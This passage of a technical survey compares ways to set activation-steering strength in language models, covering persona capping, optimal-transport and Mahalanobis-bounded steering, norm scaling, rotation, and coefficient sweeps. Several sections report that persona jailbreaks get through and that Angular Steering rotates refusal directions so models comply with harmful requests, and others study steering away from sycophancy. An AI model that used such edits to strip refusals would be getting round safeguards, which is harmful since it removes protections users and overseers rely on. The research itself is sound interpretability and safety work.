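To choose τ, Lu and colleagues collected projections from 912,000 responses, some from the default Assistant and others from the model in different roles. They tested the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and found that the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They add that the average Assistant response lies at about this percentile. (That is hard to reconcile with the Assistant's position near the top of the axis, unless the percentile counts down from that end. Anyone reusing the rule should check the threshold against the model's default responses.)

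Capping had to cover several neighbouring layers to be useful. Capping 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful responses to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona by nearly 60%, without lowering scores for instruction following, knowledge, maths or emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues used the same jailbreaks and tests to choose the layers and the percentile, so these results may somewhat overstate the benefit of capping.

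The threshold also depends on the language of the reference text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured Qwen's default responses in 31 languages against a threshold calibrated in English. Only the English average was above it. Capping would therefore edit ordinary responses in the other 30 languages, and the edits would generally be largest in languages with less text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not test how these edits would affect the responses. The edits might help, since models tend to be easier to jailbreak in those languages.

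The mean gap also varied across languages. Yoo and colleagues built a separate axis for each language. The axis had a length of 23.2 in English and 28.3 in Chinese, and was generally shorter in languages with less web text. A coefficient of 1 would therefore give edits of different sizes in different languages.

### Matching the target's spread

In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) try to match the spread of the target text's activations as well as their average. Their method, Linear-AcT, comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving the points as little as possible. It adjusts each number in the activation vector separately instead of moving the whole vector along one steering direction.

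For each number, they record its values on source texts and on target texts, sort both lists, and pair the smallest with the smallest and so on. They then fit a straight line to the pairs:

T(a) = ωa + β

If the two distributions have the same shape, the slope ω is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. (The formula for ω printed in the paper divides by the target's variance where least squares requires the source's, which appears to be a misprint.) A strength λ then mixes the original value with the transported one:

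a ← (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

The value stays at a when λ = 0 and moves all the way to T(a) when λ = 1. Suppose the source values have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the target values an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The line is then T(a) = 0.5a + 3.5.

| Original value | Shift by the mean gap | Linear-AcT, λ = 0.5 | Linear-AcT, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.5 | 2 |
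| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 |

The original value of 5 is two standard deviations above the source average. Shifting it by the difference between the two averages moves it to 8, which is four standard deviations above the target average. Linear-AcT moves it to 6, which is two standard deviations above the target average, the same relative position it had in the source.

Rodríguez and colleagues fit the lines one layer at a time because an edit at one layer changes the values at the next. When removing a behaviour, they leave any value outside the range observed in the source text unchanged, since they have no data on what it should become.

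They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B by inducing seven concepts and generating 500 sentences at each strength. The concept appeared most often at λ ≈ 1, in a median of 87% of sentences. Above 1, it appeared less often and perplexity rose quickly. A version that shifts values by the mean gap without changing their spread peaked at about 2.5, and a version of Inference-Time Intervention needed about 5 for a similar result. A strength of 1 also worked best for reducing toxicity, for increasing truthfulness and for controlling style in two image generators.

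This is good evidence that the target distribution can be used to choose a workable strength in advance. However, the method did not always beat a simple shift. In Gemma, both methods at a strength of 1 cut toxic continuations from 4.2% to between 0.5% and 0.6%. A strength of 1 also corresponds only to the amount of the concept in the target texts, so its effect depends on which texts the user collects.

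### In-Distribution Steering

Linear-AcT treats each number in the activation separately, and Rodríguez and colleagues leave joint distributions to future work. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, model several dimensions together and calculate the largest edit that keeps the activation within the target distribution. The procedure has five steps:

1. They separate prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour from prompts on which it does not, and record the activation at the last token of each. The difference of means at each layer is the steering vector.
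2. They reduce the activations to fewer dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data varies most. They keep enough directions to cover 40% of the variance.
3. In this smaller space, they measure how far an activation x is from the examples that show the behaviour, using the Mahalanobis distance, d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ). Here μ is the examples' average and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. The limit, ε, is the 95th percentile of these distances.
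4. For each token, they find the largest α that keeps d within ε. Since d² is a quadratic function of α, the condition has the form aα² + bα + c ≤ 0, and its largest solution is α = (−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a. If no α satisfies the condition, they use α = −b / 2a, which brings the activation as close to the examples as the steering direction allows.
5. They steer only at layers where the vector separates the two groups of prompts well, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) above 0.7.

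Step 4 takes the largest permitted α, so the method pushes even a token that already shows the behaviour to the far edge of the distribution. It limits the edit but does not aim for a typical activation.

Vogels and colleagues compared this with fixed coefficients of 1 and 1.5 times the mean gap and with MERA, which they implemented as a one-sided target. The scores below are the net share of wrong answers that steering corrected, averaged over six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The single-token tasks include multiple-choice questions and spam detection.

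| Method | Single-token tasks | Free text | Perplexity of free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.38 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Fixed, α = 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| Fixed, α = 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

In-Distribution Steering corrected the most answers, and its text was only slightly less predictable than text from fixed steering. MERA often broke down in free text, and on one prompt it repeated the word "here" in bold type. But Vogels and colleagues had calibrated MERA's target on a dataset of spam messages and reused it for every behaviour, so its failures are weak evidence about targets measured on data for the behaviour being steered.

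The comparison with fixed steering is also incomplete because it tests only two fixed coefficients. In Gemma 2 2B, the average coefficient across all layers and tokens was 0.12 to 0.33 for In-Distribution Steering but only 0.08 for the fixed coefficient of 1, presumably because the latter was applied to just a few layers. Some of In-Distribution Steering's advantage may therefore come from steering more. On the refusal task, where the two averages were closest, the fixed coefficient corrected 93% of answers, compared with 92% for In-Distribution Steering, and had lower perplexity.

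### Ordinary values in an abnormal combination

Even if every edited value is ordinary by itself, the combination may not be. Suppose that a model has one feature for weddings and another for brides. On ordinary text, both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they follow a joint normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9. For this pair, the Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19

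where x is the wedding value and y the bride value. A token from an unrelated passage starts at −1 on both features, and steering raises only the wedding feature, to 2.

| Wedding, bride | d² | Ordinary tokens at least this far out |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 (before steering) | 1.1 | 59% |
| 2, −1 (wedding raised) | 45.3 | about 1 in 7 billion |
| 2, 2 (both raised) | 4.2 | 12% |

About 2% of ordinary tokens have a wedding value of 2 or more, and 16% have a bride value of −1 or less, but almost none have both. Raising both features is a larger edit but produces a much more natural activation.

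Target steering and capping along the wedding direction would allow the abnormal point because they check only one projection. A difference-of-means vector would change both features if the texts used to build it differed in both. But researchers often match their examples closely to isolate one concept, and if the examples were matched on brides, the vector would not include that feature.

Linear-AcT edits both the wedding and bride features but fits a separate straight-line map to each. Such maps don't change the correlation between features when their slopes are positive, so the result is natural only if the two features are already correlated in the source text as they are in the target text. If they were unrelated in the source text, the method could match the average and spread of each feature and still produce many tokens with the wedding feature but not the bride feature.

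The Mahalanobis distance used in In-Distribution Steering detects the problem. With a 95% limit, the squared distance d² can't exceed 5.99, so an edit that raises the wedding feature alone would have to stop at about 0.07, while raising both features together could take them to about 2.4.

However, the PCA step can hide the mismatch again. In this example, the direction given by the sum of the two features covers 95% of the variance, so a rule that keeps enough directions to cover 40% would keep only that one. Along it, the abnormal point is just half a standard deviation from the average, and the method would allow the wedding feature to rise to 4.8. The mismatch shows up in the difference between the features, which PCA discards because it varies so little in ordinary text. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but any closely linked features create low-variance directions like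 this one.

Limiting changes to other features doesn't solve the problem either. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) describes COAST, a method that fixes the projection at a target value while minimising the expected change along non-target feature directions. If brides counted as a non-target feature, COAST would tend to keep its value near −1, leaving the activations close to the combination that ordinary text almost never produces.

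## Scaling strength by the activation norm

Measuring a mean gap or a natural range takes examples of the target behaviour. Measuring the activation norm takes only ordinary text, and one rule then gives the edit for any steering vector:

h ← h + r‖h‖v̂

Here v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and r is the relative strength (Raj's η).

### What the ratio controls

Because of normalisation, later layers respond to an activation's direction and not to its length. Suppose h has a norm of 20 and is perpendicular to v̂. After an edit of length α, the share of the normalised vector that lies along v̂ is

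α / √(α² + 400)

and the share that lies along the original activation is 20 / √(α² + 400). These shares are cosines, so their squares add up to 1.

| α | r | Share along v̂ | Share along the original | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 14° |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 27° |
| 20 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 40 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 63° |
| 100 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 79° |

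Up to about r = 0.5, the steering direction makes up a large share of the steered activation, while the original activation keeps most of its share. Beyond r = 1, the steering vector is larger than the original activation, which holds what the model had computed about the text.

### Why norms differ

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the norm tends to grow with depth. If all the outputs were equally long and perpendicular to one another, the norm would grow with the square root of the number of layers. Outputs that point the same way make the norm grow faster.

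*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) describes the growth of the activation norm across layers as exponential and illustrates it with Qwen2.5 7B. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) examined the same model and found a less regular pattern, with rapid growth in the early layers, a stable stretch in the middle and another steep rise near the output.

Models also differ in width, and a vector with four times as many entries of the same typical size is twice as long. Architecture also affects the norm. Gemma 2 normalises the output of each attention and feed-forward block as well as the input. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* suggests that this is why norms vary so much in Gemma.

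### Each token's norm or the layer's average

Xenos and colleagues use each token's own norm, while Raj uses the layer's average. The two methods give nearly the same result when norms vary little across tokens. But if a token's norm is half the average, an edit scaled to the layer average with r = 0.5 has a true relative strength of 1.

Outliers cause problems whether the edit is scaled by the layer's average norm or by each token's own norm. In many transformers, the first token of a text has a far larger norm than the rest. Suppose the first token has a norm of 2,000 and the other 99 have a norm of 20. The average is then about 40, so at r = 0.5 a layer-average edit has a norm of about 20, as large as an ordinary activation and twice the intended 10. Using the median instead would avoid this. Scaling by each token's own norm gives ordinary tokens the intended edit of 10, but gives the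 first token an edit of 1,000.

A few very large coordinates can distort the norm in the same way. If 4,095 of an activation's coordinates have a size of 0.3 and the last has a size of 100, the norm is about 102, but the norm without the last coordinate is only about 19. An edit at r = 0.5 would have a norm of about 51, more than twice that of the other coordinates combined. Leaving the outlier out of the norm would give a more moderate edit, although the model's own normalisation includes it.

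### Strengths chosen in Contrastive Covariance Subspaces

Xenos and colleagues applied the per-token rule to three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, steering one layer in each. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), first subtracts the mean of all the concepts' average activations from the target concept's average. To remove incidental differences in topic or style, it then keeps only the part of the result that lies in directions in which the target's activations vary more than the other concepts' activations.

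They swept r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They don't report the score at each strength, but they do list the best strength for each of 50 AxBench concepts. The table counts the concepts in each range for CCS:

| Best r | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 37 | 32 | 31 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 7 | 11 | 17 |

The median best r was 0.6 in Llama and Qwen and 0.7 in Gemma, close to the half-norm edit that worked best for the Eiffel Tower feature. A search with this kind of vector can sensibly start at 0.6, but 0.6 is a poor default for every concept because the best r varied widely. For words related to fishing, it was 0.5 in Llama, 0.6 in Qwen and 0.9 in Gemma. Six concepts in Qwen and four in Gemma did best at 1, the highest value tested, so their true optimum may be higher.

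Some of this variation is probably noise. Xenos and colleagues picked each strength by its score on the same AxBench prompts they used for the final result, with only ten prompts per concept. On TruthfulQA, they chose strengths separately on two parts of the data, and for Gemma the best r was 0.4 on one and 0.8 on the other. Either the score barely changes between those values or the test can't reliably identify the best r.

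The best strength also depended on the method used to build the vector. With a difference-of-means vector in Llama, 16 of the 50 concepts did best at r = 0.1, the lowest setting above zero, presumably because stronger steering didn't help. CCS scored 75% to 151% higher than difference of means on AxBench across the three models. Both methods used the same scaling rule and grid, so the gain came from a better direction rather than from norm scaling. Prompting still did better than CCS on AxBench, scoring 0.97 against 0.78 in Llama.

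Steering also produces smaller gains when the text must be more fluent and relevant. In tests of emotional writing, Xenos and colleagues reported the strongest effect among settings that passed a minimum score for fluency and relevance. Raising that minimum from 50 to 90 out of 100 reduced the average improvement over the unsteered models from 349% to 276% for CCS, and from 291% to 180% for the difference of means.

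A strength that works for a single reply may be too high for a conversation. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen, the share of fluent replies under difference-of-means steering fell from 65% to 13%, while the share that expressed the concept stayed near 50%. Xenos and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to repetition loops. Under CCS, the share of fluent replies fell only from 98% to 83%.

### Does relative strength predict damage?

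The recent paper *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* also scales its edits by the activation norm, mainly to compare models of different sizes. Raj's data provide a test of how far such comparisons hold.

Raj chose steering coefficients for seven behaviours, in both directions, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The coefficients were allowed to lower accuracy on three multiple-choice tests by at most 3 percentage points. Raj then measured how well the steered models predicted Wikipedia text, which had played no part in choosing the coefficients. Perplexity rose by 6.6% on average. Larger relative strengths generally did more harm, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between relative strength and the rise in cross-entropy.

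Relative strength predicted the loss of reasoning ability less well. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10 percentage points on average, and the size of the drop had a rank correlation of 0.57 with relative strength. That test used only 64 questions, so noise may partly explain the weaker correlation.

The same relative strength also seems to raise cross-entropy more in some models than in others. The linear correlation between relative strength and the rise in cross-entropy was between 0.71 and 0.94 within each model, but 0.63 across all four. One would expect such a drop if each model had its own slope. Raj concludes that relative strength helps separate the size of an edit from its location but doesn't remove the need to choose a strength for each model.

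### Calibrating many layers at once

One proposal from an online forum uses layer norms to steer many layers together. It measures the average norm n at each layer on a small set of prompts and sets

α = k · n / √d

where d is the number of coordinates in the residual stream and k is a multiplier shared by all layers. With 4,096 coordinates and k = 1, the relative strength is 1/64, or 1.6%, at every layer.

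The proposal was tested by steering four instruction-tuned models towards and away from safe behaviour, at layers between 40% and 90% of the way through each model. At k = 1, Qwen's safety score rose from 89.6% to 97.3% and Gemma's from 98.9% to 100%. All four models broke down at k = 3.

Edits to successive layers accumulate in the stream, so their total can be much larger than the 1.6% edit at each layer. In a 32-layer model, the method would steer about 16 layers. If the norm stayed constant and the layers in between did not change the edits, the total would reach 25% of the norm at k = 1 and 75% at k = 3. Real norms grow with depth, so the true totals would be somewhat smaller, but still much closer than 1.6% to the strengths used when steering a single layer.

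Dividing by √d treats the concept direction as if it were a random direction in d dimensions, which has a typical projection of ‖h‖/√d. This assumption is doubtful because researchers choose a concept direction along which activations differ. In Qwen2.5 7B, Vu and Nguyen found that harmful and harmless prompts project onto opposite sides of zero along the refusal direction. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, the mean gap is about one-seventh of the norm. Activations in that model have 3,584 coordinates, so a random projection would typically be one-sixtieth of the norm, less than an eighth of the gap.

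Within one model, the mistake matters little, because √d is the same at every layer and only rescales the multiplier k. However, it leaves no theoretical reason to expect k = 1 to work. All four models broke down at k = 3, but this is only modest evidence that norm scaling makes models more comparable, because it comes from so few models and a single kind of behaviour. Steering the same layers with one unscaled coefficient would show how much the scaling contributed.

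### Rotating at constant norm

Vu and Nguyen avoid changing the norm at all. Angular Steering picks a plane, finds the part of the activation that lies in it, and turns that part to a chosen angle θ:

h ← h − h_P + ‖h_P‖ (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Here h_P is the part of h inside the plane, b₁ is the refusal direction, and b₂ is a perpendicular direction that captures how the refusal direction changes from layer to layer. The new part has the same length as h_P, and the part of h outside the plane does not change, so the norm of h stays the same.

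The rule also limits the size of the edit, whereas an added vector can be any length. If the part of the activation inside the plane is 10% as long as the whole activation, even a half-turn moves the activation by only 20% of its norm.

Vu and Nguyen rotated activations throughout six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, testing every 10 degrees around the circle. The models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back again. An adaptive version rotates only activations with a positive projection onto the refusal direction. With this method, the models' scores on 100-question versions of six standard benchmarks generally stayed near or above their unsteered levels.

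Qwen2.5 3B was the exception, with scores that dropped on all the benchmarks between 160° and 280°. Vu and Nguyen suggest that several features share the plane in such a small model, so rotating one also rotates the others. Without the adaptive rule, both 3B models wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles, and Qwen's output included stray refusals in Chinese.

For refusal, rotation was no more effective than a well-tuned addition, as both eliminated standard refusal phrases in all six models. Rotation is easier to tune, because a user searches over one angle between 0° and 360° instead of an unlimited coefficient for each layer. It did much worse in tests by Xenos and colleagues, where it raised Llama's emotion score only from 16.5 to 18.1, compared with 58.6 for a difference of means. One possible reason is the cap, since rotation can change an activation only slightly if little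 of it lies in the plane.

### A normal norm with an abnormal activation

Qwen2.5 3B lost accuracy although its activations kept their original lengths, so preserving the norm is not enough to prevent damage. The problem is clearer in another plane that Vu and Nguyen tried, which contains both the refusal direction and the activation. The whole activation lies in that plane, so rotating it to 0° gives ‖h‖b₁, which has the original norm but retains no other information about the prompt.

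The table gives the highest perplexity at any angle for three of the models:

| Model | Fixed plane | Plane containing the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.0 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.3 | 35.1 |

Benchmark scores also fell substantially in the second plane, except near 90°. At that angle, the rotation removes the refusal component and leaves the other directions in their original proportions.

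Dang and Ngo report that Angular Steering often produced spikes in perplexity, especially in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They blame the spikes on its formula, which they argue changes the activation's norm. But their proof shows only that the formula can return a different vector at 0°, and a different vector can have the same norm. The spikes therefore occurred at constant norm. Their own version produced no spikes in eight models, probably because it rotates activations only at layers where the two groups of prompts project with opposite signs. It also rotates every activation by the same angle rather than to the same angle, which preserves differences between tokens.

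Keeping the norm constant isn't always best, either. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* tested seven models on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Linear probes detected these concepts about as well after the researchers scaled every activation to length 1, while probes given only the norm performed near chance, so the concepts were evidently encoded in the direction. But when the researchers turned activations until their cosine similarity with the steering direction was 0.7, making them 20% longer than normal, the largest increase they tried, gave the lowest perplexity in every comparison. The extra length cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and hardly changed the steering effect.

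The paper suggests that a longer vector has more room for other information about the text. Normalisation gives the next layer the same input whatever the vector's length, so that layer can't benefit directly. The benefit must come when later layers add their updates to the vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that these updates are limited in size. The same update changes the direction of a longer vector less, so if strong steering makes the updates abnormal, extra length would reduce their effect.

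### Equal strength for unequal concepts

The activation norm measures the length of the whole vector, while a concept may account for a small or large part of it. In the invented example above, an edit at r = 0.3 was two mean gaps long. For a concept whose averages were four times as far apart, the same edit would be half a gap long. A strength that overshoots for the first concept may therefore barely affect the second.

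Such differences also occur within a single model. *ORBIT* (2026), which steers several personality traits at once, found that the lengths of the traits' vectors varied substantially across layers and that different traits had the longest vector at different depths. Scaling every vector to length 1 discards this information, which a user could restore by reporting the mean gap alongside r. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, for example, the median CCS strength of 0.6 would be about four mean gaps.

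The same relative strength can also have different effects at different depths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steered SAE features in a 2B model whose activation norm was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. It reports that the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 and made the text incoherent. For that to be true, the coefficients must multiply the norm, so the relative strength was the same at both layers. The text was usable at layer 22 but not at layer 24, perhaps because an edit so close to the output acts almost directly on the choice of words. Late in a 9B model, by contrast, most features needed more strength than the researchers had tested with the same approach.

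## Searching for a coefficient

Maximum activations, mean gaps and activation norms give steering strength a unit, but someone still has to choose the number. Researchers usually do this with a sweep, which tests a series of coefficients and picks one from the measured results. A careful sweep has five steps:

1. Choose a unit and a range that runs from strengths with no visible effect to strengths that clearly break the text.
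2. Generate answers to a set of tuning prompts at every coefficient, including zero, because some prompts bring out the behaviour without steering.
3. Score each answer for the target behaviour and, separately, for quality.
4. Pick a coefficient with a selection rule decided beforehand.
5. Keep that coefficient fixed and measure both scores again on new prompts.

If the chosen coefficient lies at the end of the range, a better one may lie beyond it, so the range needs extending before step 5.

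### Three selection rules

Suppose that a sweep gives these average scores, each from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented:

| α | Target behaviour | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 94 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 91 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 72 | 80 | 75.8 |
| 4 | 85 | 55 | 66.8 |
| 5 | 92 | 20 | 32.9 |

Choosing the coefficient with the largest effect gives α = 5, where the text is barely usable. Maximizing the harmonic mean gives α = 3, and choosing the largest effect with a quality of at least 90 gives α = 2.

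*AmbiSteer* (2026) steers vision-language models to ask for clarification or list the possible answers when a question is ambiguous. It picks positive coefficients to maximise the rate of the behaviour and negative ones to minimise it. Only the limits of the search range or the way the behaviour is scored can stop this rule from choosing coefficients that produce broken text.

The harmonic mean, which Wu and colleagues used to pick a factor for each AxBench concept, needs no threshold, but it treats behaviour and quality as interchangeable. A coefficient that scored 91 for behaviour and 50 for quality would tie with α = 2, although the two would suit different uses.

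A quality limit makes the acceptable damage explicit, and the chosen coefficient depends on that limit. In the table, lowering the limit from 90 to 80 raises the chosen coefficient from 2 to 3, and lowering it to 50 raises the coefficient to 4. *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) accepts a setting only if perplexity no more than doubles and the model keeps at least 99% of its MMLU score, then chooses the accepted setting with the strongest effect.

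This kind of rule tends to select a coefficient that does nearly as much damage as the rule allows. When Tallini and colleagues steered DeepSeek 7B away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, their method cut the sycophancy score from 57.0 to 14.9. Perplexity rose from 10.7 to 20.4, close to the doubling that the rule allowed, while the MMLU score barely changed.

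Sometimes the goal is a particular level of a behaviour rather than the maximum. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) picks the coefficient that brings a model's answers closest to a country's position in the World Values Survey. A stronger effect would overshoot that position even if it didn't degrade the text.

### Degeneration first, then a quality budget

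Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a two-step search. The first step finds α⋆, the largest strength before the model clearly degenerates. Signs of degeneration include putting nearly all the probability on a few tokens and making next-token predictions that hardly depend on the prompt. The second step searches between 0 and α⋆ for the coefficient at which the model expresses the concept most strongly without exceeding a set limit on quality loss, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

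The first step can take little compute, because both signs appear in the next-token probabilities. A user could run twenty unrelated prompts at increasing strengths and stop when the predictions become nearly identical across prompts, without generating answers or using a judge. But α⋆ is only an upper limit, and text can lose relevance and accuracy well below it. In the simplified model, the concept's probability always rises with α, so without a budget the second step would return α⋆.

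The quadratic law for cross-entropy roughly predicts where the budget runs out. In the three-token example, the rise was about 0.36α², so the law predicts a limit of α ≈ 0.53 for a budget of 0.1. The exact limit is 0.48. This estimate is good enough for placing the grid, but not for skipping the measurement. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest the procedure in their conclusion and report no test of it.

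### A protocol for reducing sycophancy

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) describe their search for a coefficient in unusual detail in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They wanted to know whether ready-made vectors from Lu and colleagues' library, for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, could reduce sycophancy as effectively as a vector built for the purpose from about 2,000 labelled pairs. They steered one middle layer in each of Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, at every token, with vectors of length 1.

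The test had 300 philosophy questions. Each stated the user's opinion and offered two answers, one of which agreed with it. Kelkar and colleagues asked every question with the answers in both orders because Gemma had a 93% bias towards option A. Their score was the log probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other, so a lower score means less sycophancy.

They chose coefficients as follows:

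1. They put half the questions in a tuning set and half in a test set, keeping both orders of a question together.
2. For Gemma, they tested ±500, ±1,000, ±2,000 and ±5,000. For Qwen, whose activations are shorter, they tested ±50, ±100, ±200 and ±500.
3. At each coefficient, they also steered with ten random vectors of length 1.
4. They picked the nonzero coefficient whose score was furthest from the random vectors' average, in the direction they expected the role to push.
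5. They repeated the choice with five random seeds, kept the most frequent answer, and fixed it for tests with three seeds.

The procedure chose a coefficient of 2,000 for all three critical roles in Gemma and 200 in Qwen. On average, steering with these roles reduced the sycophancy score 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen.

Kelkar and colleagues chose the ranges less systematically than the rest of the method, by watching where each model broke down, and they list this among the study's limitations. Also, between 12% and 15% of the test questions used with each test seed had appeared in the tuning half for another seed. This overlap probably had little effect because there were only eight coefficients to choose from, but nobody has measured it.

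### Why the rule let degraded outputs through

Kelkar and colleagues flagged a setting as degraded when the rate of agreement fell to about 50% and the score came close to that of the random vectors, but they did not use the flag when choosing coefficients. The flag is still needed when scores are compared against random vectors, because a broken model may not score the same with every vector. The score compares only the two answer letters, and a gap between them can persist in a model that can no longer write a sentence.

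This happened with the Pacifist role in Qwen. The rule gave a coefficient of 500, at which the model wrote "the truth that is the truth" over and over, and Kelkar and colleagues left the result out of their main comparison. Their claim that choosing coefficients on the tuning questions avoided the range where models collapse holds for the critical roles but not for Pacifist. Discarding flagged coefficients before step 4 would have forced a different choice.

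Measuring distance from the random average can also favor a coefficient that moves the score in the wrong direction. Kelkar and colleagues expected the Peacekeeper role to raise sycophancy, yet the rule chose a coefficient of −200 in Qwen, where the role lowered the score by 0.71. Random vectors lowered it by an average of 1.10 at the same coefficient, so Peacekeeper scored 0.39 above the random average. A rule that also required a change in the expected direction from the unsteered model would have rejected this coefficient.

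### What random vectors can rule out

Random vectors serve as controls for the effect of adding any vector of the same size. In Gemma, they lowered the sycophancy score by an average of 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the effects of the critical roles were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond that average. In Qwen, the critical roles had larger effects, between 1.70 and 2.27, but random vectors also lowered the score by an average of 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.91. The roles' effects were therefore only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, which makes Gemma the clearer success despite its smaller raw effects.

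The comparison works only if the random vectors have the same length as the steering edit. A separate check of factual answers used one random vector in Qwen at a coefficient of 2,000, a default left over from the settings for Gemma. All 16 answers were repetitive nonsense. The roles used a coefficient of 200, so those answers can't be used to judge whether the roles' directions were special.

Even a random vector of the same length as the steering vector can be too weak a control, because the later layers may respond less to a random direction than to a learned one. Raj added two stricter controls. The first was a steering vector rebuilt after swapping the two answers in about half of the example pairs, which kept the text and format of the examples but removed the contrast. The second was a random vector rescaled until it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as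 the steering vector did, to within 10%. Both controls had an average effect close to zero on the target behaviour, so neither the style of the examples nor general disruption explains Raj's results.

### Noise

Picking the coefficient with the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates how well it works. Suppose nine coefficients are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest score will be about 7 points above the true value on average, and the choice of coefficient will be pure chance. Scoring the chosen coefficient again on new prompts removes the exaggeration but doesn't correct a bad choice.

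Small test sets are common. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, chose layers and coefficients for multiple-choice questions using 50 validation questions per behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, one coefficient chosen to increase sycophancy lowered it from 86% to 82% on the test questions. The difference is two questions out of 50, and a change that small in either direction may be due to chance.

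Raj guarded against noise by requiring the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, and not just the measured change in accuracy, to stay within the quality limit on each of three tests. The rule could also choose zero, meaning no steering. Raj applied it to all 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, and then checked every nonzero choice on new questions:

| Allowed loss of accuracy | Nonzero coefficients chosen | Passed for both behaviour and accuracy |
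|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 (77%) |

The average effect on behaviour was nearly the same on the new questions (0.124) as on the validation questions (0.125). At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 coefficients still had their intended effect, and most of the failures were on the accuracy check.

Raj acknowledges that failing that limit is weak evidence of damage. Suppose steering changes the marking of 5% of 1,500 answers, half for better and half for worse. The true loss is zero, but the confidence interval extends about 1.1 points below zero, so the coefficient fails. The test needs enough questions to detect a loss the size of the limit.

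### Variation between prompts

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers across 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. They tested 45 strengths for difference-of-means vectors and 18 for vectors from linear probes. GPT-5-nano labelled each answer as understeered, successful or oversteered.

The share of successful answers rose and then fell as strength increased, but stayed low throughout. Across all the strengths tested, only 11% to 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and method. The best strength and the width of the usable range differed greatly between concepts. Some concepts went from no effect to broken text within a range small enough for a coarse grid to miss. Prompts also mattered, but less than concepts did.

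An average over prompts can hide this variation. If steering works on half the prompts only at coefficients from 2 to 4, and on the other half only at coefficients from 5 to 7, no single coefficient can work on more than half of them.

The format of the tuning prompts matters too. Raj chose coefficients using two-option questions, then tested them on open-ended ones, where a language model rated each answer from 0 to 4. Steering changed sycophancy as intended, with average ratings of 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. But the average for hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions. A coefficient for open-ended answers is therefore best chosen by testing it on open-ended questions.

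### Judge error

By design, a sweep produces a lot of broken text, on which automatic judges are least reliable. Hundia and colleagues found that a judge could label nonsense as hallucination, one of their target behaviours. Before choosing a layer and coefficient, they kept only the combinations for which more than 28 of 32 answers were at least somewhat fluent. They report that most combinations had either very few broken answers or a large majority of them, so the exact cut-off probably mattered little.

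Simple scorers can also miss successes. Kelkar and colleagues steered Qwen with the purpose-built vector and first graded its 16 factual answers by looking for keywords, which gave it a score of 9. An AI model later reviewed the answers and found the correct fact in all 16. The keyword scorer had marked agreement that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging.

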